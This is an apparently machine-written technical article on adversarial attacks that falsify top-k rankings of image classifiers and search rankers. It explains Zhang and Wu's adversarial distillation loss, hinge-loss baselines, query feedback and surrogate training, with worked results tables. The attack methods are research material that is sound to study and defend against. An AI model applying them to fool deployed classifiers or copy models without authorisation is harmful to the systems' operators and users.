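# Adversarial attacks on top-k rankings and the use of distillation in them

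## Ranked outputs, adversarial examples and the meanings of distillation

Many machine-learning systems output a ranked list. An image classifier can return the five highest-scoring labels for a photograph, and a search engine returns the ten or so highest-scoring documents for a query. A top-k adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to the input of such a system that makes the first k entries of the list wrong. Some attacks only remove the right answer from those entries. Others make the entries match, in order, a list the attacker chose in advance.

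*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) introduced the place-by-place version, with a method based on knowledge distillation, which is a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. Attackers also use distillation more literally. If they cannot look inside a system, they can train a local copy on its outputs and work out the attack on the copy. In the news, "distillation" refers to copying a commercial model. These uses have less in common than you might expect from the shared name, but telling them apart requires some background.

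### From scores to a sorted list

A classifier has a fixed menu of answers. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the work on this subject, has 1,000 classes in its usual form. The network takes in an image (typically 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each), turns it through many layers into a vector of features, and then computes one raw score per class from those features. The raw scores are called logits. They can be any real number, and only their differences matter. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

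$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Suppose a network has only three classes and gives a photograph the logits 5 for agama (a kind of lizard), 3 for frilled lizard and 1 for shovel. With $T = 1$, softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The ranked output is the list of classes sorted by probability, and the top-k output is its first k entries, with or without the probabilities attached. Softmax never changes the order, so an attacker who cares only about the order can work on the logits directly.

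Real lists are messier below first place. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) prints the twenty highest classes that the network DEiT-S gave for a photograph of an agama. Frilled lizard is second and common iguana is fifth, which is sensible, but shovel is third and reel is fourth.

A ranker computes a relevance score $f(q,d)$ for a query $q$ and each document $d$, then sorts the documents by score rather than choosing from a fixed set of outputs. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a pipeline. A fast first stage picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents, normally by encoding the query and the documents separately. A slower neural ranking model then reads the query together with each candidate and determines the final order. The common quality measures cover only the top K results, because those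 are the ones users look at. A document's position also depends on its competitors' scores, so its own score can rise without moving it up if the document above it still scores higher.

### Adversarial examples and their size

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to an original sample but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The idea is older than deep learning; researchers fooled linear spam filters this way in 2004. For images, the altered input is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and "similar" means that $\delta$ is small under some norm.

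Three norms are in common use. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. These norms can give very different values for the same change. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which attack papers scale to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image, gives an ℓ1 norm of about 590, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.52 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under all three norms.

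The usual visibility threshold for ℓ∞ is 8/255, or about 0.031: no colour value may move by more than eight steps out of 255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, use it for the small images of the CIFAR collections and halve it to 4/255 for ImageNet. They took such thresholds from earlier literature, which had set them so that the true label of the image should stay the same. That is a weaker condition than invisibility, and people do in fact see the changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged bird photographs as altered or untouched. At 8/255 their success rate passed 80%, though they did poorly at the smallest budgets. (They had seen an example of a strongly altered image first and knew what to look for, which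 a person glancing at a photograph does not.)

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacks at the same 8/255 budget with everyday edits. On LPIPS, a common measure of perceptual distance, the attacked images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping by two pixels and resizing. So 8/255 is a reasonable convention for "small", but staying under it doesn't show that nobody would notice the attack.

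A perturbation that is small under one norm may not be small under another. Zhang and Wu's attack minimizes the ℓ2 norm. With its longer search, it made the network ResNet-50 return randomly chosen ordered lists of five labels, using perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.35, roughly the same as changing every value by one step. Their average ℓ∞ norm was 0.043, or about eleven steps, which exceeds the usual limit.

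### Access and success

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit. (Paniagua and colleagues prefer the term "clear-box".) In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST also recognizes cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case.

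Score-based black-box attacks use the model's probabilities or logits, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. A ranked list without scores gives the attacker more information than the label alone but less than the scores. In a transfer attack, which is also black-box, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a different model whose weights are visible, then submits it to the victim model, hoping it also works there.

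The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which it reaches its stated goal. Experimenters normally count only inputs that the attacked model classified correctly before the attack. The rate means little without the perturbation size and the amount of computation used. Zhang and Wu adapted an older attack, by Carlini and Wagner, as a baseline for ordered lists of five labels. Against the same network, it succeeded on 29% of randomly chosen targets when each step of its search ran for 30 iterations, and on 100% when each ran for 1,000.

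### Four goals, from loose to exact

The classic adversarial attack changes the top label, either to any wrong label (untargeted) or to one the attacker chose (targeted). Attacks on ranked outputs can have three stricter aims. An untargeted top-k attack pushes the correct label out of the first k places. An unordered top-k attack fills those places with a chosen set of labels in any order, and an ordered top-k attack fills them with chosen labels in a chosen order. If the chosen labels exclude the true one, a successful ordered attack also meets the unordered aim, and a success at either also meets the untargeted aim.

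Counting the outputs that would satisfy each goal shows how the goals differ. A classifier with 1,000 classes can return about 9.90 × 10^14 ordered top-5 lists. With one correct label, these lists divide up as follows.

| Goal | What the top five must look like | Ordered lists that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Change the top label | The true label is not first | About 9.89 × 10^14 |
| Untargeted top-5 attack | The true label is absent | About 9.85 × 10^14 |
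| Unordered top-5 attack | The chosen five labels, in any order | 120 |
| Ordered top-5 attack | The chosen five labels, in the chosen order | 1 |

Nearly every possible list meets the first two goals. The figure of 9.85 × 10^14, or 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995, is also the number of ordered five-label lists that an attacker could demand. Five labels can be arranged in 120 ways, so these lists contain about 8.2 × 10^12 different sets of labels. For the twenty-label lists that Paniagua and colleagues attempt, there are about 8 × 10^59 possible ordered lists.

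In terms of logits, an ordered attack on the list $t_1, \dots, t_k$ looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_k} > z_j \quad \text{for every class } j \text{ not on the list,}$$

while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. With 1,000 classes that makes 999 inequalities, and the attack fails if a single one does. An unordered attack needs only the lowest logit in the chosen set to beat the highest logit outside it.

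The counts in the table measure how specific a goal is, which is only loosely related to how hard it is to achieve, because some lists are easier to reach than others from a given image. Zhang and Wu tested their attack on ResNet-50 with two kinds of five-label target list that are equally rare by the table's counts. The shorter search succeeded 99.9% of the time when the targets were the five wrong labels that the network scored highest for the unaltered image, and 68.6% of the time when they were the five it scored lowest.

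The goals are also easy to confuse in practice. Paniagua and colleagues motivate ordered attacks with a hypothetical tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker wants to turn "very high" into the plausible sequence moderate, low, minimal. An unordered attack, they suggest, might instead give low, very high, minimal, which would look suspicious. But that output would be a failed unordered attack, because "very high" is not in the chosen set. A successful one could return minimal, moderate, low, and it is less clear whether a clinician would find that odd.

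The definition of a successful attack is also ambiguous when an image has several correct labels. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a black-box attack, defines an untargeted attack as successful once any one of the true labels has left the top K. However, the margin that the method tries to increase turns positive only when all of them have left. These criteria are equivalent for an image with one true label, but when there are several, the success rate depends on which criterion is used.

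### Knowledge distillation, and what else goes by the name

Distillation was originally meant to reduce computation. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than using one network, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. According to the short history in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble in 2006. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and its usual form.

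Knowledge distillation uses the information in the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers. Given a photograph of a BMW, the network may assign a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". An ordinary training label, which says only "BMW", omits this information. The large model, called the teacher, therefore supplies a full probability distribution, or "soft target", for each training input, and the small model, called the student, learns to reproduce it.

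A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the differences between the other classes are tiny. Raising the temperature makes them larger. At $T = 5$, the three logits from the lizard example give 0.472, 0.316 and 0.212 instead of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, in the same order. The student trains at the same temperature, then runs at $T = 1$. Its main loss term is the cross-entropy between its softened distribution and the teacher's, and a second, usually smaller term trains it on the correct label. Because the gradients from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, Hinton and colleagues multiply the main term by $T^2$ to keep the two in balance. At very high temperatures, the procedure reduces to matching the teacher's logits, provided each set of logits is shifted to have mean zero.

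On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained on the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In an experiment more relevant to security, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like, which shows that a model's full output reveals much more than its answer alone.

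Adversarial distillation, the attack that Zhang and Wu introduced, shares little with ordinary distillation beyond the matching of distributions. The attacker designs a probability distribution with the wanted labels on top in the wanted order, then alters the image until the victim's output comes close to it. The attacker trains no second model and leaves the victim's weights fixed, changing only the image. There is no teacher in the ordinary sense, because the target distribution comes from a formula that the attacker chose. Zhang and Wu speak of using distillation "in an opposite direction".

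A distilled surrogate is a second model, a local student that the attacker trains on the outputs of the victim, which acts as teacher. The attacker then builds attacks on the student and transfers them to the victim. Strictly, distillation needs the teacher's scores, which a search engine does not publish. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls its copy of a search ranker, which learned only from the order of results, an "imitation" model, though its introduction also links it to knowledge distillation. Using "distillation" more loosely to include such copies is convenient and does not affect how the attacks work. Distillation has also been used as a defense, to train classifiers that were meant to be harder to fool.

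News reports in 2026 used "distillation attack" in a different sense, to mean copying a commercial model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. Both documents call distillation a legitimate technique and object to its unauthorized use. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that the company's new countermeasures reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

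Commercial copying and surrogate training both involve querying someone else's model and training a new one on its outputs. A company that copies a rival's model wants the copy to be good at the same tasks, but an attacker can use a mediocre surrogate as long as the inputs that fool it also fool the victim model.

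## Why a ranked output changes what an attacker wants and learns

The case for treating ranked outputs as a separate security problem rests on three claims. A ranked list gives an attacker more to falsify than a single label does. It also gives more feedback per query, so finding an attack ought to take fewer queries. Finally, it provides better training data for anyone who wants to copy the model. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

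### What an ordinary attack leaves in the list

An attack that changes the top label can leave the rest of the list nearly intact. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu measured how often this happens by attacking ResNet-50 with the targeted Carlini-Wagner method and three untargeted methods. FGSM, the simplest of the three, takes a single step along the gradient of the network's error. PGD takes several steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step keeps some of the direction of previous steps.

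| Attack | Success rate | True label in top 3 | In top 5 | In top 10 | In top 100 | Mean rank of true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, short search | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, long search | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 2.6 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 25.5% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
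| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

The long Carlini-Wagner search succeeded on every image, but the true label stayed in the top five for 87.0% of them. The true label's mean rank of 2.6 is consistent with the rest of the row only if ranks start at zero, which puts it between third and fourth place in ordinary counting. PGD also succeeded on every image, but it left the true label in the top five for only 6.7% of them. The true label's mean rank under PGD was 306.5, compared with roughly 500 for a label placed at random among 1,000.

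Most of this follows from the loss functions. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_p + \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ \max_{c \neq t} z_c - z_t\right)$$

where $t$ is the target label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero as soon as the target has the highest logit. Take the lizard photograph from earlier, with logits of 5 for agama, 3 for frilled lizard and 1 for shovel, and let shovel be the target. Once the attack reaches, say, 3.1 for shovel, 3.0 for agama and 2.9 for frilled lizard, it has nothing more to gain from changing the ranking. Only the size penalty is left, and it pulls the image back toward the original, where agama came first. The attack therefore tends to settle just across the boundary, with the true label close behind the target.

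This also explains why the long search left the true label higher in the ranking than the short one did. With 1,000 iterations for each value of $\lambda$ instead of 30, the attack finds smaller perturbations, which usually leave more of the original ranking in place. The long search is therefore a worse attack against a system that uses five labels, even though it is better by the usual standard of success rate and perturbation size.

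The three untargeted methods instead maximize the cross-entropy on the true label $y$, $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the true label's logit is $-(1 - p_y)$. When the network gives agama a probability of 0.867, the attack pushes agama's logit down with strength 0.133, and when the probability has fallen to 0.01, the strength is 0.99. The push keeps getting stronger after the attack has succeeded because the loss has no term that stops it.

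The comparison is imperfect because the attacks differ in both perturbation size and goal. Zhang and Wu write that the untargeted attacks' perturbations are "usually much larger", which they attribute to a lack of explicit constraints, but the table doesn't report sizes. PGD does limit the size of its perturbations, but nothing in it favors staying below that limit. Only Carlini-Wagner had to reach a particular label. The table therefore shows that an attack can have a perfect top-1 success rate and still almost never remove the true label from the top five. It doesn't show how far PGD would push the true label down the ranking with a perturbation as small as Carlini-Wagner's.

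Zhang and Wu conclude that a 100% success rate can make people overconfident about an attack, especially if a later component bases its decision on the top five.

The same figures are mildly reassuring for a defender. In 87.0% of the cases that the attacker counts as successes, the right answer would still be available to a person who checks five suggestions, or to a second model that re-scores five candidates. A longer list is thus an obstacle as well as an opportunity for the attacker, who now has to remove the true label from all of it. This protection is weak, because PGD usually removes the label even though it wasn't designed for lists. Attacks that are designed for lists can also leave the label nearby. Zhang and Wu's extension of the Carlini-Wagner loss to ordered lists, for example, ignores the true label's position below place k, so a successful top-5 attack can leave it sixth.

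### Coherent lists and detection

An attacker who controls the whole list could also make it look believable. Paniagua and colleagues argue this with two invented scenarios, the cancer-risk tool described earlier and a traffic system that sets its lights by the kind of vehicle it sees: emergency vehicle, public transit, commercial vehicle, personal car or bicycle. An attacker who wants to delay personal cars makes the system rank commercial vehicle first and public transit second. The researchers suggest that an unordered attack might rank emergency vehicle first and commercial vehicle second, which traffic operators would soon notice.

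Neither scenario gives a strong reason to control the order of the labels. The traffic example has the same flaw as the medical one. "Emergency vehicle" is not in the chosen set, so an unordered attack that produced it would have failed. If the lights respond to the top label, a top-1 attack that outputs "commercial vehicle" does the same damage. It is also unclear why a system that mistakes cars for vehicles with higher priority would delay the cars.

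In the medical example, a simple consistency check would require the probabilities to decrease on either side of a single peak, so each level after the first must be next to one already on the list. Of the six possible orders of moderate, low and minimal, four pass and the two that put "low" last fail. Choosing the order therefore helps an attacker pass the check, but choosing three neighbouring levels matters more.

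Paniagua and colleagues present evading detection only as a potential advantage of a coherent list. They reasonably note that many attacks produce nonsensical lists, with labels from unrelated categories, and that a detector could exploit this. A coherent list would then have a "higher potential" to fool it. But they name success rate and perturbation norms as the measures for judging attacks, and neither measures whether an attack evades detection. Their example attack doesn't use a coherent list either. Its twenty randomly drawn targets begin with sea cucumber, barrow, odometer and bloodhound.

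Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) make a stronger version of this claim in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, a later paper on an attack called RisingAttacK. They write that an attacker who dictates all the top predictions evades simple "Top-1 changed" detectors. This can't be right under their own definition, which excludes the true label from the target list. Every successful ordered attack on a correctly classified image therefore changes the top label, so a detector that reacts to such changes would react to all of these attacks. Their illustration compares the list cat, car, fish with "cat" alone, and both have the same top label.

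A detector that looks for incoherent lists would also flag some unaltered images. The RisingAttacK paper prints the top thirty labels that four networks gave for a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird. ResNet-50 starts with five shorebirds, but ranks grey whale sixth and screwdriver fifteenth. DenseNet-121 ranks breakwater fifth and academic gown eighth. A coherence check might work on the first four or five labels for this image. Over twenty labels, it would raise frequent false alarms unless it were set so loosely that it missed many attacks.

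A proper test would fix the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images, then compare how often the detector catches coherent and random target lists at the same perturbation size. It would also include ordinary top-1 attacks designed to evade the detector, because if those succeed, the attacker has little reason to spend extra effort on a coherent list. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found detection to be as hard as building a defense.

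### Who uses the rest of the list

One objection is that many systems act only on the top answer, and the real-world evasion cases that NIST describes fit it well. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. Those attackers wanted a single result, a face match. Attackers of a commercial phishing detector wanted their pages to pass as harmless. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring rather than by optimization.

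These cases come from security products, which naturally output a yes or no, so they can't show how common it is elsewhere for systems to use a whole ranked list. But they do count against some of the proposed examples. Paniagua and colleagues include face unlock among the systems that use entire ranked lists, yet a phone either unlocks or stays locked. Recommendation systems, which they also mention, fit much better because, like search engines, they output a list, and people use entries below the first. Even there, an attacker will often care only about the position of one item.

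### More feedback per query

NIST describes the predictions that an attacker gets from a query as "labels or model confidences". A ranked list without scores does not clearly fit either category.

With 1,000 classes, the top label carries at most about 10 bits of information, and an ordered top-5 list at most about 50. An attacker who submits a series of slightly different images will learn less than this per query, because the model will mostly return the same list.

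In the lizard example, suppose a small change lowers only the agama logit, from 5 to 4. A score-based attacker sees the probability of agama fall from 0.867 to 0.705, but an attacker who sees only the ranking learns nothing, because the order is the same. Now suppose the change instead lowers frilled lizard from 3 to 2 and raises shovel from 1 to 2.5. Agama is still first, but shovel has overtaken frilled lizard, so an attacker who wants shovel on top learns that the change helped. An attacker who sees only the top label would learn nothing until shovel reached first place.

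A ranked list helps in this way only while the target class is in the visible part. A randomly chosen target among 1,000 classes will usually start far below fifth place, where the attacker can't see it move. The claim is therefore sound for a target already near the top, but weaker for an arbitrary one. The richer feedback also matters less for easy goals. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, so the feedback is more useful to an attacker who wants to control several places in the ranking at once.

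### Better data for a copy

A ranked output also gives more information to an attacker who wants to copy the model. A top label shows that one class scored higher than 999 others. An ordered top-5 list settles 4,985 of the 499,500 pairwise comparisons in a complete ranking. The additional comparisons involve the classes the model scores highest for the image, and these are the relationships that made soft targets useful in Hinton and colleagues' experiments. But the list omits the distances between scores, so a student can learn that "garbage truck" outranks "carrot" but not by how much.

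It is unclear whether this makes attacks better. NIST says model extraction is often a step toward other attacks, and cites researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a shadow model and applying what they learned to the real system. But it also cites several papers in which attackers trained an ensemble of surrogate models without querying the victim at all. If attacks built on a surrogate trained on public data transfer well enough, better data from the victim adds little. NIST lists two main factors in transfer: the victim's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The richness of the victim's output is not one of them, although it could still affect how many queries a good surrogate needs.

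### Does NIST recommend testing with k > 1?

To support their threat model in the RisingAttacK paper, Paniagua and colleagues write that "security evaluations now recommend K > 1" and cite a NIST guideline, SP 800-226. They say the guideline devotes a discussion to private top-k selection, with a paper by Durfee and Rogers as its main example, and conclude that regulators need tests for falsified rankings.

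*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers a different subject, differential privacy, which is a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. It guarantees that the result of an analysis will be about the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Organizations usually achieve this by adding random noise to the results. NIST describes the publication's subject as the privacy loss to entities whose data appears in a dataset.

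In differential privacy, top-k selection means releasing the most frequent elements of a dataset without revealing any user's contribution. Durfee and Rogers (2019) study this problem in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*. For example, a coffee chain might want to publish its five best-selling drinks. The chain itself adds noise, which may put the sixth most popular drink on the list, and accepts that error to protect privacy. In an adversarial attack, an outsider makes a calculated change to an input to produce a particular error. Testing whether the list survives the chain's noise therefore helps show how useful the statistics are, but not whether a classifier can resist an attacker.

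The draft guideline (Near and Darais, 2023) doesn't contain the discussion. It has sections on counts, sums, averages, and minimum and maximum queries, but none on top-k selection, and it doesn't cite Durfee and Rogers. The closest passage is about histograms, where the presence or absence of a category can reveal something about a person. NIST may have added material before the final version, though its announcement describes the changes as making the language more precise. Any added passage on private top-k selection would still be advice about publishing data, so the citation doesn't support the claim that security evaluations recommend K > 1.

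The more relevant NIST document is its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines the goal of evasion as changing a sample's classification to a class the attacker chooses, which is the top-1 goal. It also recommends testing defenses against strong attacks adapted to them. For a system whose users rely on five labels, that would reasonably include an attack on all five. Zhang and Wu's measurements support such a test better than the privacy guideline does.

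## Ordered attacks by adversarial distillation

Zhang and Wu published two versions of their work on ordered attacks. The 2019 version covers lists of one and five labels on the networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The version for a 2020 workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, adds lists of two and ten labels and a third network, AOGNet-12M. Both versions compare adversarial distillation with a baseline that extends the Carlini-Wagner attack to lists. The two attacks use the same search procedure and differ only in the loss function.

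### From a list to a loss function

As stated earlier, the attack seeks the smallest perturbation that puts the chosen labels $t_1, \dots, t_k$ in the first k places, in order. An optimizer can't work with this ranking constraint directly, because the network is highly nonlinear, so the images that satisfy the constraint don't form a simple region, and a yes-or-no condition doesn't show which way to move. Zhang and Wu therefore keep the form of the Carlini-Wagner objective, $\|\delta\|_p + \lambda \cdot L(x+\delta)$, and design a loss $L$ that falls as the output gets closer to the whole target list. The attack keeps the colour values in range by passing them through the tanh function, whose output is bounded.

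### The baseline: a hinge loss for lists

A hinge loss is zero once a condition holds and grows in proportion to the violation. The published extension of the Carlini-Wagner loss has one hinge for each place on the list:

$$L_{CW}^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\ \max_{j \notin \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j - \min_{j \in \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j\right)$$

The $i$-th term compares the lowest logit among the first $i$ targets with the highest logit among all other classes. For $k = 1$, the sum is the original Carlini-Wagner loss. It reaches zero when the whole list is in the right order, or tied.

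The 2019 version of the formula subtracts $z_{t_i}$, the logit of the $i$-th target, instead of the minimum over the first $i$ targets. Both formulas are zero for the same outputs, but they guide the search differently. In the lizard photograph example, the logits are 5 for agama, 3 for frilled lizard and 1 for shovel. If the attacker wants shovel first and frilled lizard second, the 2019 formula gives (5 − 1) + (5 − 3) = 6, and its gradient raises the logits of both targets. The published formula gives (5 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 8, and both terms raise only shovel's logit until it reaches frilled lizard's.

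It isn't clear which formula produced the baseline results. The top-5 figures are identical in the two versions, down to the second decimal of the success rates, so the formula in the text probably changed without a new experiment. The comparison doesn't depend on those figures alone, however. Paniagua and colleagues later reimplemented both attacks for the QuadAttacK paper using the published formula, and the baseline still lost clearly.

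### Designing the target distribution

Adversarial distillation replaces the hinges with a full probability distribution for the victim's output to match. Zhang and Wu compare the design to label smoothing, a training technique that makes a network less overconfident by moving a little probability from the correct label to the others. They build the distribution in three steps.

First, the targets get evenly spaced logits, with the first target highest:

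$$z^{AD}_{t_i} = Z - (i-1)\gamma, \qquad Z = 10,\ \gamma = 0.3$$

Second, every other label $l$ gets a logit based on its similarity in meaning to the targets:

$$z^{AD}_l = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(t_i, l) + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors of two class names, which ranges from −1 to 1. GloVe is a public set of word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The constant $\alpha$ scales the similarity, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. Third, softmax turns all the logits into probabilities.

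With three targets, 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0$, the target logits are 10, 9.7 and 9.4, and the other 997 logits are practically zero. The exponentials of the target logits are about 22,026, 16,318 and 12,088. Those of the other labels are about 1 each, or 997 together, which brings the total to 51,429. Dividing by this total gives:

| Label | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First target | 10 | 0.428 |
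| Second target | 9.7 | 0.317 |
| Third target | 9.4 | 0.235 |
| Other 997 labels together | About 0 | 0.019 |

Each target gets about 74% of the probability of the one above it, because $e^{-0.3}$ is 0.74. Each remaining label gets about 0.00002.

The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which lets similarity in meaning affect the result. A label with an average similarity of 0.5 to the targets gets 1.65 times the probability of an unrelated one. Zhang and Wu call this a "knowledge-oriented" attack and count it among their main contributions, but the similarities can have only a small effect. Even if the 997 other labels all had the highest possible similarity to all three targets, together they would get only 5.1% of the probability. Zhang and Wu never ran the attack with $\alpha = 0$, which they attribute to the computational cost. The results therefore don't show whether the word embeddings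 help, since the gain over the baseline could come entirely from matching a distribution.

The formula doesn't treat the true label specially either. Zhang and Wu designed a whole distribution partly to push the true label into a "safe" zone far from the top. With random targets, the true label usually gets a logit near zero, like most other labels. But if the attacker picks targets that resemble the true label, that resemblance makes the formula place the true label among the highest non-targets. The table of true-label ranks that motivated the method omits the method itself, so how far it pushes the true label down remains unmeasured.

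The constants also limit the length of the list. With $\alpha = 1$, a non-target can have a logit of up to 1. The thirtieth target has a logit of 1.3, but the thirty-first would have 1.0, so with more than thirty labels the designed distribution might not rank every target above every non-target.

### Matching the distribution

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Writing $\hat p$ for the victim's output and $P$ for the designed distribution,

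$$L_{AD}^{(k)} = KL(\hat p \,\|\, P) = \sum_c \hat p_c \log\frac{\hat p_c}{P_c}.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, whereas the hinge loss reaches zero as soon as the ranking is right.

Zhang and Wu say they use the KL divergence as in network distillation, but their formula reverses the arguments. Hinton and colleagues train the student with the cross-entropy $-\sum_c P_c \log \hat p_c$, where $P$ comes from the teacher. This equals $KL(P \,\|\, \hat p)$ plus a constant, so the teacher's distribution comes first and weights the sum. In Zhang and Wu's formula, the victim's current output weights the sum.

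The order of the arguments matters most at the start of the attack. The derivative of Zhang and Wu's loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$\hat p_c\left(\log\frac{\hat p_c}{P_c} - KL(\hat p \,\|\, P)\right),$$

while for ordinary distillation at temperature 1 it is $\hat p_c - P_c$. Suppose the victim gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and each of the three targets 0.001, with the remaining 0.097 spread evenly over the other 996 labels. The two losses then push the logits with these strengths:

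| Label | Current probability | Designed probability | Push under $KL(\hat p \,\Vert\, P)$ | Push under $KL(P \,\Vert\, \hat p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.9 | 0.00002 | 0.84 down | 0.90 down |
| First target | 0.001 | 0.428 | 0.016 up | 0.427 up |
| Second target | 0.001 | 0.317 | 0.016 up | 0.316 up |
| Third target | 0.001 | 0.235 | 0.015 up | 0.234 up |
| Other 996 labels together | 0.097 | 0.019 | 0.80 up | 0.08 down |

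The attack starts out much like an untargeted one, pushing the true label down and nearly everything else up. The targets get little of the upward push because the victim model gives them little probability. The ordinary order would pull the first target up about 27 times as hard. The attack's early behavior fits one of Zhang and Wu's stated aims, to combine the strengths of targeted and untargeted losses.

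The published order also penalizes a missing target less. If the victim's output matches the design except that the third target has a probability of one in a million, the attack has failed, but the published loss is only about 0.27, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary order. The ordinary order therefore seems more natural for a goal that requires every label on the list. It might still do worse in practice, since the attacker may be unable to raise the probabilities of all the targets at once, and neither version of the paper compares the two orders. Zhang and Wu suggest trying other measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats its two arguments alike.

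### Searching for a small perturbation

The weight $\lambda$ balances the attack's success against the size of the perturbation. If it is too low, the size penalty dominates and the image hardly changes. If it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The best value differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search, lowering $\lambda$ after a success and raising it after a failure.

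A budget of 9×30 means nine values of $\lambda$ with 30 optimization steps each, or 270 steps for one image and one target list. A budget of 9×1000 means 9,000 steps. Each step runs the network forward to get the output and backward to get the gradient. Both attacks penalize the ℓ2 norm, though the results also include the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

Zhang and Wu took 1,000 images that all three networks had classified correctly from the ImageNet validation set, two from each of 500 randomly chosen categories. They report best, average and worst cases. They define the best and worst cases as the easiest and hardest targets among all incorrect classes, but this can't be literally true for lists of five, since there are nearly 10^15 of them. They seem to have used five random lists per image, because every average success rate is a multiple of 0.02%, or one success in 5,000 attempts. The worst case is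 then probably the share of images on which all five lists succeeded, which is how Paniagua and colleagues define it in the RisingAttacK paper. This measure is demanding but covers only a tiny sample of the possible lists.

### Results

These are the average-case results on ResNet-50. The ℓ2 norms are averages over successful attacks.

| List length | Budget | Success, hinge loss | Success, distillation | ℓ2, hinge loss | ℓ2, distillation |
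|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9×30 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 9×1000 | 100% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 9×30 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 4.95 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 9×1000 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 9×30 | 29.3% | 80.7% | 7.94 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 9×1000 | 100% | 100% | 2.16 | 1.35 |
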